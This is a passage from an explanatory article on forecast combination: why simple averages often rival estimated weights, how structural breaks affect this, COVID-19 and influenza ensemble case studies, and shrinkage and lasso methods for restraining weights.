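If the forecasts are equally accurate, the gain from better weights is zero whatever their correlation. The Survey of Professional Forecasters is close to this case. Elliott and Liao found that most pairs of forecasters in it had similar error variances and strongly correlated errors.

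The effect of correlation is less straightforward. Lee and Seregina (2021) point out in *Learning from Forecast Errors* that forecasters make common mistakes because they use the same public information. For example, participants in the European Central Bank's survey tend to overstate or understate euro area growth together. A shared error affects every forecast equally, so no set of weights that sums to one can remove it. The error cancels out of d and leaves the best weights unchanged, but it adds to V*, so the relative gain is smaller.

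Suppose an unpredictable event adds the same error, with a variance of 1, to both forecasts in the example. Their error variances become 2 and 2.2, and the correlation between their errors rises from 0.80 to 0.89. The best weight on the first forecast is still 0.72, but the gain over equal weights falls to 1.1%, and estimated weights now need about 88 periods of data to match equal weights.

Correlation can have the opposite effect when it doesn't come from an added shared surprise. If the variances stay at 1 and 1.2 while the correlation rises to 0.9, the best weight on the first forecast becomes 0.94 and the gain rises to 4.4%. The second forecast is now mostly a noisier version of the first, so giving it half the weight is a larger mistake. So a high correlation alone doesn't show that the simple average is close to optimal.

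In *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, Elliott (2011) simulated the effect of shared surprises on three forecasts. Apart from the surprises, one forecast was much more accurate than the other two, and the best weights were 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. Elliott first estimated the weights from the first 40 of the 80 periods in each simulated record, then re-estimated them as each new period arrived. The table shows how much larger the error was with a simple average than with the estimated weights, and how often a significance test on the full record rejected equal weights.

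| Standard deviation of the shared surprise | Extra error of the simple average | Test rejects equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.2% | 100% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 85% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 56% |
| 4 | −0.4% | 36% |
| 7 | −2.5% | 18% |

The break-even rule explains the change of sign. At a standard deviation of 4, the best weights would give a gain of 3.3%. Estimating two weights loses 5% with 40 periods of data and 2.5% with 79, which roughly cancels that gain. The test still rejected equal weights in more than a third of the records, so evidence that the best weights are unequal does not show that estimating them will help. By the same argument, estimated weights should do relatively better at short horizons, where less of the outcome is unpredictable, and Elliott found this effect in forecasts of US economic series.

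With more than two forecasts, equal weights are exactly optimal whenever every row of the covariance matrix of the forecast errors has the same sum. Each error then has the same covariance with the average error, which is the condition for the smallest variance. The correlations between forecasts can differ. For example, four equally accurate forecasts have equal row sums if each has a correlation of 0.6 with two of the others and 0.3 with the third.

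Real covariance matrices rarely meet this condition exactly, so Elliott and Liao drew random ones to see how large the gain usually is. They assumed that all the forecasts had the same error variance, that none of the correlations or best weights were negative, and that the shared surprise had the same variance as each forecaster's own error. The great majority of the gains were below 5%. With seven forecasts and 100 periods, the loss from estimation is 6%, and nearly all the gains were smaller than that. With 200 periods the loss falls to 3%, but about 90% of the gains were still smaller. Adding forecasts increased the loss from estimation without increasing the typical gain much.

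### When the gain is large

Estimated weights can easily beat the simple average when one forecast or group of forecasts is much better than the rest. They can also beat it when the forecasts' errors have opposite signs and different sizes. If one forecast's error is always −2 times the other's, putting two-thirds of the weight on the more accurate forecast and one-third on the other cancels the errors completely, while the simple average leaves an error half the size of the smaller one.

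Negative weights are another way to cancel errors, and Elliott and Liao's simulation results depend heavily on whether the best weights can be negative. In one set of simulations, they drew random covariance matrices under the same assumptions as before, including that the best weights were nonnegative, and estimated the weights from 100 periods. The simple average beat the estimated weights in every setting. When they drew new matrices without requiring nonnegative best weights, the estimated weights won in every setting. With four forecasts and a shared surprise of the same size as each forecaster's own error, the mean squared error in the first set was 1.534 for the simple average and 1.559 for the estimated weights. In the second set, it was 1.578 for the simple average and 1.520 for the estimated weights.

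So this explanation of the puzzle depends heavily on whether the best weights are all positive. The survey data support the assumptions of similar accuracy and positive correlation, but positive weights are an additional assumption, because positive correlations don't guarantee them.

Elliott and Liao also asked how badly the simple average can do when all three assumptions hold. In the worst case, the best combination drops some of the forecasts and averages the rest. Consider three forecasts, A, B and C, whose errors each have a variance of 1, ignoring any shared surprise. The errors of A and B are uncorrelated, and C's error has a correlation of 0.5 with each. The average of A and B has an error variance of 0.5, and C's covariance with it is also 0.5, so adding C can't reduce the variance. The simple average includes C, which raises the variance to 5/9, or about 0.556.

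The damage is greater when the unhelpful forecasts are numerous and nearly identical, because together they take up most of the weight. The next table gives mean squared errors from Elliott and Liao's simulations of this worst case, which used 100 periods to estimate the weights and a shared surprise with a variance of 1.

| Forecasts | Number worth keeping | Best weights | Simple average | Estimated weights |
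|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 1.556 | 1.530 |
| 8 | 7 | 1.143 | 1.156 | 1.230 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.200 | 1.303 | 1.293 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.500 | 1.734 | 1.614 |

When only one of the eight forecasts is unhelpful, the simple average still beats the estimated weights, even though the covariances are as unfavorable to the average as the assumptions allow. When six of the eight are near-copies, the simple average does much worse than the estimated weights. Elliott and Liao consider that case unlikely in practice, because a forecaster would notice the copies and remove them. This is a reasonable defense of the simple average only when someone has examined the forecasts.

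### Matching the best member or beating it

The break-even rule compares estimated weights with equal ones, but does not consider whether any combination can beat its best member. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that many comparisons mix up two goals. Combining for adaptation aims to match the best member without knowing in advance which one it is, in cases where no combination could do much better. Combining for improvement aims to beat every member, in cases where the members have different strengths.

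Trying to improve on the best individual forecast adds more loss than trying only to match it. Qian and colleagues cite results by Yang (2004) on the smallest extra loss that any method can guarantee in the worst case, without assuming that the forecasts are unbiased or that their errors behave the same way over time. With m forecasts and a record of T periods, where T is larger than m², the extra loss is proportional to m·log(1 + T/m)/T for finding the best combination and log(m)/T for matching the best forecast. For ten forecasts and 200 periods, these expressions are about 0.15 and 0.012. They leave out constant factors, so they show how the extra losses scale, not their actual sizes.

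Qian and colleagues illustrated the distinction with two simulations. In the first, the outcome depended on one variable, which only one of the two forecasts used. The other forecast was the average of past outcomes. It added no useful information, so this was a case for adaptation. If the predictable part of the outcome has the same variance as the noise, the simple average of the two forecasts has a long-run mean squared error 25% higher than that of the good forecast. In the second simulation, the outcome depended on two variables and each forecast used one of them, so combining could improve on both.

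Two simulations compared the simple average with regression weights and with AFTER, a method that shifts weight toward whichever forecast has performed best so far. In the first simulation, AFTER either beat the simple average or came very close to it. Regression did worse than AFTER throughout, and worse than the simple average when the outcome was hard to predict. In the second simulation, AFTER did worse than the simple average because it is designed to find the single best forecast. Regression did best when the outcome was fairly predictable, but estimation error made it worse than the simple average when the noise was large.

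Part of regression's advantage in the second simulation came from its freedom to choose weights that didn't sum to one. The two variables were independent and each forecast captured only its own variable's effect, so the best combination gave each forecast a weight of 1. The simple average was best only among weights that summed to one.

A researcher who applies AFTER to the second problem, or regression to the first, may find that the simple average wins and report another instance of the puzzle. Qian and colleagues see this mismatch between method and problem as a separate cause of the puzzle. Models trained for different values generally call for improvement, since none of them is meant to be best on every value. Their developer therefore usually faces the second problem, where estimating the weights adds more error.

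Qian and colleagues also question how robust the simple average is. In their simulations, its error grew when they added a useless forecast or a copy of an existing one, while AFTER's barely changed. This weakness may not show in published comparisons because researchers usually discard poor models before combining the rest. In another simulation, Qian and colleagues ranked a set of models and combined only the best. AFTER's error was about 5% lower than the simple average's when they kept the top 80% of models, but the difference almost disappeared when they kept the top 10%. Some of the simple average's success may therefore come from how researchers chose the forecasts. Qian and colleagues also suspect publication bias, since researchers have little reason to emphasize the simple average when it does badly.

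### The cost for any smooth loss

The break-even rule concerns squared forecast errors, but a similar result holds for other measures of loss, including those used to tune combinations of language models. Suppose a developer chooses k free weights by minimizing the average loss on n independent examples. Compared with the best possible weights, the expected excess loss on new examples of the same kind is about

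tr(H⁻¹G) / (2n).

H and G are k-by-k matrices evaluated at the best weights. H contains the second derivatives of the expected loss, which measure how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from the best ones. G is the covariance matrix of the gradient from a single example, which shows how that example's loss changes with each weight. G is large when the gradients differ a lot between examples. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

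The formula follows in three steps:

1. At the best weights, the gradient is zero on average over all possible examples. Over a sample of n examples, it differs from zero by chance, with covariance G/n.
2. Tuning moves the weights until the sample's average gradient is zero. This takes a step of about −H⁻¹ times the average gradient, so the errors in the weights have covariance H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n.
3. An error of δ in the weights raises the expected loss by about ½δ′Hδ. Averaging this over samples gives ½tr(H · H⁻¹GH⁻¹)/n, which simplifies to tr(H⁻¹G)/(2n).

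The forecasting result follows when the loss is the squared error e² of a combination of two forecasts. Its first and second derivatives with respect to w are 2e·d and 2d², so H = 2·var(d). At the best weight, e and d are uncorrelated. If they are also independent, G = 4V*·var(d). Then H⁻¹G = 2V*, and dividing by 2n gives V*/n, the same increase in expected squared error as before, with n in place of T. With m forecasts, the trace of H⁻¹G is 2V*(m − 1), and the increase is V*(m − 1)/n.

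Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what actually happened. With this loss, if the best-weighted combination gives the true probabilities, H and G are equal and estimation error adds k/(2n) to the loss. Tuning seven free weights on 500 examples would then add about 0.007 in natural-log units. If the combination is wrong even with its best weights, H and G can differ, and examples with very uneven gradients can make the added loss much higher.

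The extra loss from estimating the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, although the errors in the weights shrink only in proportion to 1/√n. It shrinks faster because the loss is flat at the best weights, so small errors do little harm. In *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts*, Zischke, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved a related result for forecasts that give a whole probability distribution. They found that, to first order, estimating the weights adds no bias or variability to the combination's performance, and the variability comes from estimating the individual models.

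Zischke and colleagues present this as contradicting Claeskens and colleagues, but much of the disagreement is about scale. "First order" here refers to effects that shrink like 1/√n, while the loss in accuracy from estimating weights shrinks like 1/n. That loss is negligible in their own application, which used 34 years of daily stock returns, but with 40 quarters of data it can easily exceed a 2% gain.

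The same formula gives the expected generalization gap. On average, tuned weights have a lower loss than the best weights on the tuning data, by about tr(H⁻¹G)/(2n), and a higher loss on new data by about the same amount. The expected gap is therefore about tr(H⁻¹G)/n, twice the excess loss. Overfitting is harmful on average when the excess loss is larger than the difference in loss between equal weights and the best weights.

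The approximation holds only if there are many more examples than weights, the best weights lie inside the permitted range, the search finds the minimum on the tuning data, and the loss changes smoothly with the weights. A count of correct answers doesn't change smoothly, because it stays the same until a change in the weights flips an answer. Developers who tune on such a score can't calculate H and G from it directly, so they have to measure the excess loss on fresh examples.

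## What happens to estimated weights when conditions change?

A longer record reduces estimation error, but even with unlimited past data, a forecaster would know only which weights had been best in the past. Those weights could still be wrong for next year if the forecasts' accuracy changed. Economists call a sudden and lasting change of this kind a structural break. It is the forecasting equivalent of distribution shift, and the break-even rule ignores it by assuming that the variances and covariances of the errors stay the same.

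### Two forecasters who swap places

Suppose forecasters A and B make unbiased forecasts with uncorrelated errors. A's errors have a variance of 1 and B's have a variance of 4. The best weight on A is 0.80, which gives a combined error variance of 0.80² × 1 + 0.20² × 4 = 0.80. The simple average has an error variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25.

Then a break reverses their accuracy, so that A has a variance of 4 and B a variance of 1. The old weights now give a variance of 0.80² × 4 + 0.20² × 1 = 2.60. The simple average still has a variance of 1.25, because its weights don't depend on which forecaster is better.

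A third option is a rolling window, which re-estimates the weights every period from only the most recent outcomes. The table uses a ten-period window and assumes the errors are normally distributed and independent over time.

| Combination | Before the break | First forecast after it | After 5 new outcomes | After 10 new outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights from a very long record | 0.80 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
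| Weights from a ten-period window | 0.90 | 2.70 | 1.43 | 0.90 |
| Simple average | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The window's weights recover fully, but slowly. They beat the simple average only after seven new outcomes, and the later gains take 22 forecasts to make up for the early losses. If A and B swapped places every 20 periods, the simple average would do better overall, even though one forecaster would always be much more accurate than the other. Weights adjust even more slowly when new data are added to a long record without dropping the old data. After 100 periods of the old pattern, the expected weight on A takes another 100 periods to fall to 0.50.

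A break does this damage only if it changes which forecasts should get more weight. If B's variance had risen from 4 to 9 while A's stayed at 1, the old weights would have given a variance of 1.00, compared with 2.50 for the simple average.

Hendry and Clements (2002) argue in *Pooling of Forecasts* that averaging can beat estimated weights even when estimation error is set aside. They assume that every forecasting model is wrong in its own way and that the process being forecast undergoes a shift, such as a lasting change in its average growth rate.

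To see why, suppose a shift adds a constant error b to one of two forecasts. If that forecast has weight w, the shift adds w²b² to the mean squared error. With weights of 0.80 and 0.20, and either forecast equally likely to be affected, the expected increase is (0.64 + 0.04)/2 × b² = 0.34b². With equal weights it is 0.25b², the lowest possible value for weights that sum to one. Equal weights lose this advantage if the shift affects both forecasts equally, and Hendry and Clements note that most forecasts miss in the same direction after an unexpected break.

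Their argument also applies to dropping forecasts. A regression gives almost no weight to a forecast that adds nothing to the others. This is sensible while conditions are stable, but after a shift the discarded forecast may be the best one available. Changing conditions could therefore explain why the most successful combinations reacted least to recent performance, a result that puzzled Stock and Watson.

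### Giving recent errors more weight

Bates and Granger anticipated changing accuracy in 1969. Their proposals, which Wang and colleagues set out, include a rolling window and a version that keeps the whole record but discounts old errors. In the discounted version, each forecast's weight is inversely proportional to

Σ δ^k · e²,

where e is the error made k periods ago and δ is a number slightly below one. With δ = 0.95, an error from 14 periods ago counts about half as much as the latest one. The precision is roughly that of an ordinary average over (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) = 39 periods, and the average age of the data is also the same as in a 39-period window. Discounting therefore avoids a sudden cutoff but faces the same trade-off as a window.

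The example of A and B shows the trade-off for windows of different lengths.

| Window | Variance in stable conditions | First forecast after the break | New outcomes needed to beat the simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 periods | 1.07 | 2.87 | 4 |
| 10 periods | 0.90 | 2.70 | 7 |
| 40 periods | 0.82 | 2.62 | 21 |

Weights estimated from a shorter window adapt sooner but are noisier, and the noise grows quickly with the number of forecasts. With five forecasts instead of two, estimating the weights from ten periods would raise the variance 80% above its lowest possible value.

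Another approach is to model how the weights change. Diebold and Pauly (1987) tried regressions that emphasized recent data, weights that followed a smooth curve over time, and weights that varied partly at random. According to Wang and colleagues, Diebold and Pauly found that time-varying weights forecast substantially better in numerical examples with several kinds of structural change. Because the examples were designed to contain breaks, they show how much the methods can gain when such changes occur, but not how often real forecasts change in this way.

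Letting the weights change had some early support from real data. *The combination of forecasts using changing weights* (1994) let the weights switch between regimes, either abruptly or gradually. This reduced the squared errors on later data in two examples, in some cases substantially. But two examples are few, and a method this flexible can also fit noise.

Clark and McCracken (2006) ran a much broader test in *Averaging Forecasts from VARs with Uncertain Instabilities*. Vector autoregressions (VARs) predict several series together from their past values. Clark and McCracken made 50 forecasts each of US output, inflation and interest rates, mostly from VARs that handled instability in different ways. They combined the forecasts for 1970 to 2005, using only the information available at each date.

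One of their methods ranked the forecasts by accuracy over the previous ten years and averaged the best quarter. The next table compares this method with the simple average of all 50 forecasts for output growth one year ahead. Each entry is the method's root mean squared error divided by that of a model that used only past output growth, so lower is better.

| Period | Simple average | Best quarter over the previous ten years |
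|---|---|---|
| 1970–1984 | 0.839 | 0.780 |
| 1985–2005 | 0.997 | 1.017 |

Selecting by recent accuracy improved forecasts in the turbulent first period but made them slightly worse in the calmer second period, when the basic model's errors were about two-thirds smaller. A forecaster relying on the past record in 1985 would have chosen to select by recent accuracy just before doing so became slightly harmful.

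More aggressive weighting did worse. Clark and McCracken also used a regression to weight the average of the best quarter of forecasts and the average of the next-best quarter. For consumer price inflation one year ahead in 1985–2005, the combination's error was 12.5% above the basic model's with a ten-year window and 11.0% above with a five-year window, compared with 6.6% for the simple average. Weights in inverse proportion to each forecast's past mean squared error were much safer and did about as well as the simple average. They stay close to equal when the forecasts have similar records, so they add little error after a break but also reduce it little when there is no break.

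### Cases and deaths in the COVID-19 pandemic

Epidemics can reverse direction within weeks, which makes them a hard test for weights based on recent accuracy. In April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began combining research teams' forecasts of weekly deaths, and in July it added cases. The teams predicted both for each state, one to four weeks ahead, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) based its official forecasts on the Hub's combinations. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Hub chose between equal and estimated weights.

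Teams submitted quantiles, such as the number of deaths that they thought the true count had a 90% chance of staying below. The Hub combined the submissions separately at each quantile. Its "untrained" combinations took the mean or the median of all the teams' numbers. Its "trained" ones used the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave each a weight proportional to

exp(−θ · s).

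Here s is the model's score over those weeks relative to a simple baseline forecast, and lower scores are better. If θ is zero, all ten models get equal weight. If θ is 5, a model with a score of 0.6 gets about 7.4 times the weight of a model with a score of 1.0. Each week, Ray and colleagues searched for the θ that would have worked best over the same 12 weeks. They fitted one number to data from every state, so estimation error was probably a smaller problem than in a regression with ten free weights.

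During nine months of development, Ray and colleagues' trained combinations beat their untrained counterparts for both cases and deaths. The researchers stopped changing the methods on May 3, 2021, and tested them on new forecasts until March 14, 2022. The trained combinations still did better for deaths but did worse for cases. The researchers measured performance with the weighted interval score, which penalizes forecasts for being too wide as well as for missing the outcome. The average score for cases was about 2,000 points worse for the trained mean than for the equal-weight median, and about 2,400 points worse for the trained median than for the equal-weight median.

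A few models forecast deaths well throughout. The trained combination gave them more weight and beat the equal-weight median nearly every week. Ray and colleagues think these models stayed accurate mainly because cases rise and fall before deaths do. A model that used reported cases could often predict a turn in deaths, but forecasters had no comparably good early signal for cases. The models that had recently forecast cases best were often just extending the current trend.

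The Delta wave shows how this made the weights worse. In July 2021, the Karlen-pypm model was the only one to predict rapid growth in cases, and it had by far the best score. It kept predicting growth as the wave began to recede, so its accuracy fell just as its weight rose, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. The same thing happened in January 2022 with the JHUAPL-Bucky model, which predicted the rise of the Omicron wave and then overshot near the peak. Across the 159 local peaks in cases that Ray and colleagues identified, training the weights improved forecasts for the peak week but made errors in the following weeks much larger.

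The median protected against a different failure, the wildly wrong forecasts that teams sometimes submitted because of software errors or faulty data. In February 2021, Ohio reported a large backlog of deaths at once, and some models treated it as a real surge. One extreme submission can shift a mean a lot but hardly moves a median. The equal-weight median usually had better average and worst-case scores than the equal-weight mean, often by a large margin, though its forecasts of cases tended to be too low.

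The Hub used the equal-weight median for most of this period and switched to trained weights for deaths in November 2021. In January 2022, it also capped any one model's weight at 0.3. Ray and colleagues had found that caps of about 0.2 or 0.3 would have greatly improved the trained forecasts of cases. They chose this range after seeing the results, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated. Most of the improvement came from short periods near the peaks, which suggests that large weights reduced accuracy mainly in those periods.

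### Seven seasons of influenza

Estimated weights did better in an influenza project that began before the pandemic. In *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza*, Reich, McGowan and colleagues (2019) combined 21 models from four research teams. The models predicted the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness over the next few weeks, and the timing and size of the season's peak. Reich and colleagues chose the weights that would have made the combined forecasts most accurate over seven past seasons.

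Before looking at the results, they specified five designs, ranging from equal weights to separate weights for every region and every quantity. They tested each design by leaving out one season at a time and estimating the weights on the other six. They scored each design by roughly the average probability that its forecasts gave to values close to the true one. The best design, with 40 free weights, scored 0.406. The other three designs with estimated weights scored between 0.400 and 0.404, so allowing the weights to vary by region brought no benefit.

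They then used the winning design to forecast the 2017–18 season in real time. That season had one of the largest outbreaks in 15 years, and in some regions the peak was more than 20% higher than any seen before. The combination scored 0.337, while the CDC's unweighted average of 28 models scored 0.321. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because more than two-thirds of the CDC's models were not among the 21. However, the estimated weights also beat equal weights on the same 21 models, both in the past seasons and in the new one. This is good evidence that the weights helped, although one new season is a small test of whether they would keep helping.

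### What makes past accuracy a useful guide

The contrast between cases and deaths suggests that estimated weights keep working when the same models remain the most accurate. Ray and colleagues checked this by calculating, with hindsight, the best weights for each week of the pandemic. These were only weakly correlated from one week to the next, so last week's best weights, even if known exactly, would have been a poor guide to this week's.

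Steady skill can't be the whole explanation, though, because the influenza models were not steady either. Ten of the 21 beat the model with the best overall average in at least one season. But the influenza project's record covered seven complete outbreaks, each with a rise, a peak and a decline. A model that did well only while infections were rising would have lost credit every time they fell. A 12-week window may cover only one part of a wave, so it can reward that kind of model.

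This explanation is plausible but untested, since Reich and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with a shorter record. The Hub tried windows of 4, 8 and 12 weeks as well as its full history and found little difference, but at that point it had less than a year of case forecasts. Ray and colleagues suggest letting the weights depend on whether infections are rising or falling, which would require a record of several waves. For someone tuning weights on prompts, more kinds of prompts would be the equivalent of more waves, because adding prompts of one kind is like adding weeks from the same part of a wave.

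Weights can be unstable even with several seasons of data. *A stacked ensemble method for forecasting influenza-like illness visit volumes* combined four models of emergency department visits. One model's weight for forecasts a week ahead was 0.64 in 2015–16 and 0.15 the next season. The weights alone can't show whether the model's relative accuracy had changed or the estimates were noisy.

A long record is also useful only if the task stays the same. The influenza project predicted the same quantities in the same regions throughout. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that the CDC's influenza forecasting program had a new target, laboratory-confirmed hospital admissions, by the 2021–22 season. A model's record on doctor visits is only indirect evidence of its skill at predicting admissions.

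The set of available forecasts can change even when the target stays the same. When Ray and colleagues applied their trained combinations to 32 European countries, the equal-weight median did better than the trained combinations for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so in many places only a few of the ten selected models had made a forecast, and those few received all the weight.

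## Which ways of restraining the weights worked in forecasting?

Estimated weights react to every accident in the record, while equal weights ignore the record entirely. Forecasters have tried many compromises. The best known is shrinkage, which pulls each estimated weight part of the way toward equality:

w = (1 − λ)ŵ + λ/m.

Here ŵ is the estimated weight on a forecast and m is the number of forecasts. The number λ ranges from 0, which leaves the estimated weights unchanged, to 1, which gives the simple average. If two forecasts have estimated weights of 0.90 and 0.10, a λ of 0.5 changes them to 0.70 and 0.30.

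### How far to shrink

As *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* explains, equal weights minimize the error from estimating the weights but ignore the error from disregarding the data. Let E be the variance that estimation adds to the combined error, and B the variance that equal weights add by missing the best weights. Shrinkage multiplies the noise in the estimates by 1 − λ and moves the weights, on average, a fraction λ of the way from the best ones to equality. The added variance depends on the squares of these misses, so it averages

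(1 − λ)²E + λ²B.

This is smallest when λ = E/(E + B). More data reduce E but leave B unchanged, so the best λ falls. The table uses the same two forecasts as before, with error variances of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.8, for which B is 0.022.

| Past periods | Best λ | Variance with estimated weights | Variance with equal weights | Variance with best shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.68 | 1.014 | 0.988 | 0.981 |
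| 43 | 0.50 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.977 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.975 | 0.988 | 0.973 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.968 | 0.988 | 0.968 |

At the break-even point of 43 periods, shrinking halfway gives half the loss of either extreme. With 400 periods, there is almost nothing to gain from shrinking.

The forecaster doesn't know B and so can't know the best λ, but a rough value often works. With λ at 0.5, the added variance is (E + B)/4, which is lower than both E and B as long as neither is three or more times the other. In the example, this holds for records of roughly 15 to 130 periods.

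Blanc (2016), in *Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models*, derived the best λ for any number of forecasts and calculated it for 1,428 monthly series from the M3 competition, the predecessor of M4. The median best λ was above 0.75 when the record was barely longer than the number of forecasts. It fell steeply as the record grew to about 25 periods and only slightly after that. Blanc estimated the error covariances from 18 forecasts per series and treated them as exact. This exaggerates the differences between forecasts, so the true best values of λ are probably higher.

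### Equal weights as a prior belief

The same formula follows from Bayesian statistics, in which a forecaster starts with a belief, called a prior, and revises it as data arrive. Suppose the forecaster believes that the best weight on the first of two forecasts is normally distributed around 0.5 with variance τ². If the estimate ŵ has a sampling variance of s², the revised belief centers on the shrunk weight with

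λ = s²/(s² + τ²).

This is E/(E + B) with τ² in place of the squared distance between the best weight and 0.5. The forecaster doesn't know that distance but may have an idea of how large such distances usually are. In the running example, a forecaster who sets τ to 0.2 would shrink an estimated weight of 0.90 to 0.61 if it came from 20 periods, but only to 0.76 if it came from 100.

Clemen and Winkler (1986) combined forecasts of gross national product and, as Blanc recounts, found estimated optimal weights too unstable to perform well. This experience supported a strong prior. A Bayesian can also put the prior on the covariance matrix and start from the belief that all the forecasts are equally accurate and equally correlated. Equal weights are optimal under that belief, and the weights move away from equality only as evidence accumulates.

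Diebold and Pauly (1990) used the data to decide how strongly to shrink, an approach called empirical Bayes. Their prior was uncertain in the same directions as the regression estimates, which moves every weight the same fraction of the way toward equality. Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, describe a simpler relative, egalitarian ridge regression. It chooses the weights that minimize

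Σ (squared errors) + c · Σ(wᵢ − 1/m)²,

where c sets the penalty for departing from equal weights. The penalty has most effect where the data are least informative, such as on how to split the weight between two nearly identical forecasts. It also works when there are more forecasters than past periods. Ordinary regression then has no unique solution, so there is no ŵ to shrink.

### When to leave the weights equal

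If the choice is only between the simple average and fully estimated weights, the forecaster needs to know how long a record makes estimation worthwhile. For two forecasts whose errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, Blanc derives a break-even length of

(1 − ρ²) · (2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₂² − σ₁²))² + 3 periods.

| Second forecast's standard deviation, relative to the first | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
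|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 423 | 318 | 154 |
| 1.1 | 113 | 85 | 43 |
| 1.2 | 33 | 25 | 14 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

A small difference in accuracy takes a very long record to exploit, but a large one can be exploited almost immediately. Based on simulations, Schmittlein and colleagues (1990) similarly recommended the simple average for records of ten or fewer errors if the standard deviations differed by at most 20% and the correlation was between −0.6 and 0.6. When Blanc reran their simulations with 10,000 repetitions instead of 100, the formula correctly identified the better method in every setting.

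Blanc and Setzer's decision rules also account for how much conditions may change. In the running example, even if the forecaster knows the old best weights exactly, they do worse than the simple average once the correlation between the errors falls from 0.80 to below about 0.60. Weights shrunk halfway, to 0.61 and 0.39, do worse than the simple average only if the correlation falls below about 0.19. Blanc therefore proposes a "robust" λ, the smallest one that would still match the simple average after any single change up to a chosen size. It offers some protection without a model of how the weights vary over time.

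### Dropping forecasters, then averaging the rest

Shrinking toward equality keeps every forecaster in the combination, including those who add nothing. Diebold and Shin therefore proposed a method with two steps, which they call the partially egalitarian lasso:

1. **Select.** Run a lasso regression, which minimizes the sum of squared errors plus c · Σ|wᵢ|. The penalty charges the same amount for each unit of weight, however little weight a forecaster has. Anyone who doesn't reduce the squared errors enough to cover the charge gets a weight of exactly zero.
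2. **Equalize.** Discard the weights from the first step, and pull new weights for the k survivors toward 1/k. This can be done with egalitarian ridge regression, with a lasso penalty on |wᵢ − 1/k|, or by simply averaging the survivors.

The second step is needed because an ordinary lasso shrinks the survivors' weights toward zero too.

Diebold and Shin tested the method on the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters. They combined predictions of annual euro area GDP growth from the 23 forecasters who had responded most often. The test covered 65 quarters, from late 2000 to the end of 2016, and they set the weights for each quarter using data from at most the previous 20 quarters. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points.

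| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Simple average of all 23 | 1.50 |
| Ordinary lasso | 1.52 |
| Egalitarian ridge | 1.50 |
| Two-step method | 1.40 |
| Best individual forecaster | 1.40 |
| Worst individual forecaster | 1.74 |

Diebold and Shin chose the penalties with hindsight, using those that gave the lowest error in the test itself. Even with this advantage, egalitarian ridge did not beat the simple average, because its best penalty was so strong that it reproduced the average. The two-step method kept about three forecasters at a time, and the best second step was again to weight them equally. Its 7% improvement over the simple average was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), which is unsurprising with only 65 quarters of data.

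Selecting forecasters was therefore the useful part, and simpler rules can imitate it. Averaging the four forecasters with the best records over the past 20 quarters gave an error of 1.41. When Diebold and Shin let past performance decide how many forecasters to average, up to six, the error was 1.44. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) applied these lassos to forecasts of stock-market variance and likewise describes most of them as effectively averaging all the forecasts or a top subset. In *Linear Hybrid Shrinkage of Weights for Forecast Selection and Combination*, Schulz, Setzer and Balla keep the two stages but select the forecasters with information criteria, which penalize a model for each additional parameter.

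Choosing the penalty without hindsight is harder. *Double spike Dirichlet priors for structured weighting* (2020) uses the same European data and reports an error of 1.542 for a two-step lasso, against 1.502 for the simple average. The paper's own Bayesian method, whose prior favors having most weights near zero and the rest nearly equal, had an error of 1.450.

Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, extended the data to the end of 2025 and so could test the methods on 36 quarters that had not been used to design them. The next table shows each method's error divided by that of the simple average. The last column leaves out 2020, when the pandemic caused enormous errors.

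| Method | 2000–2016 | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step method, best penalty for 2000–2016 | 0.930 | 1.065 | 1.214 |
| Two-step method, penalty from cross-validation | 0.964 | 1.027 | 1.134 |
| Best average of up to six forecasters, 20-quarter window | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 |
| Best average of up to six forecasters, window of up to 40 quarters | 0.916 | 0.974 | 1.020 |

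The penalty that had worked best in the first period made the forecasts worse than the simple average in the second, so a single tuning parameter can overfit too. Cross-validation, which tests each penalty on past quarters left out of the fit, did not prevent this. The two subset averages kept a gain of about 3%, though this could easily be due to chance in such a short test.

Shin also had an AI coding agent search for better rules on the 2000–2016 data. In three separate searches, the agent tried 661 versions in total and produced three rules, with errors 14%, 49% and 19% lower than the simple average's. On the later data, the first two rules' errors were still 5% and 19% lower, but the third's was 9% higher. The second rule subtracted 80% of an estimate of the combination's error in the previous quarter. Without that correction, its 19% gain shrank to 1%.

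A forecaster could not have made this correction in real time. In the first quarter of 2007, the survey asked about growth up to the third quarter, when the outcome for the second quarter was still unknown. But Shin's evaluation follows Diebold and Shin's design and lets each rule use outcomes up to the quarter before the one being predicted. The extra information matters less for rules that use 20-quarter records than for rules that react to the last quarter or two. One of the latter, which averaged the forecasters who had done best in the past two quarters, had an error of 1.36, the lowest of Diebold and Shin's simple averaging rules.

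### Limits on the weights

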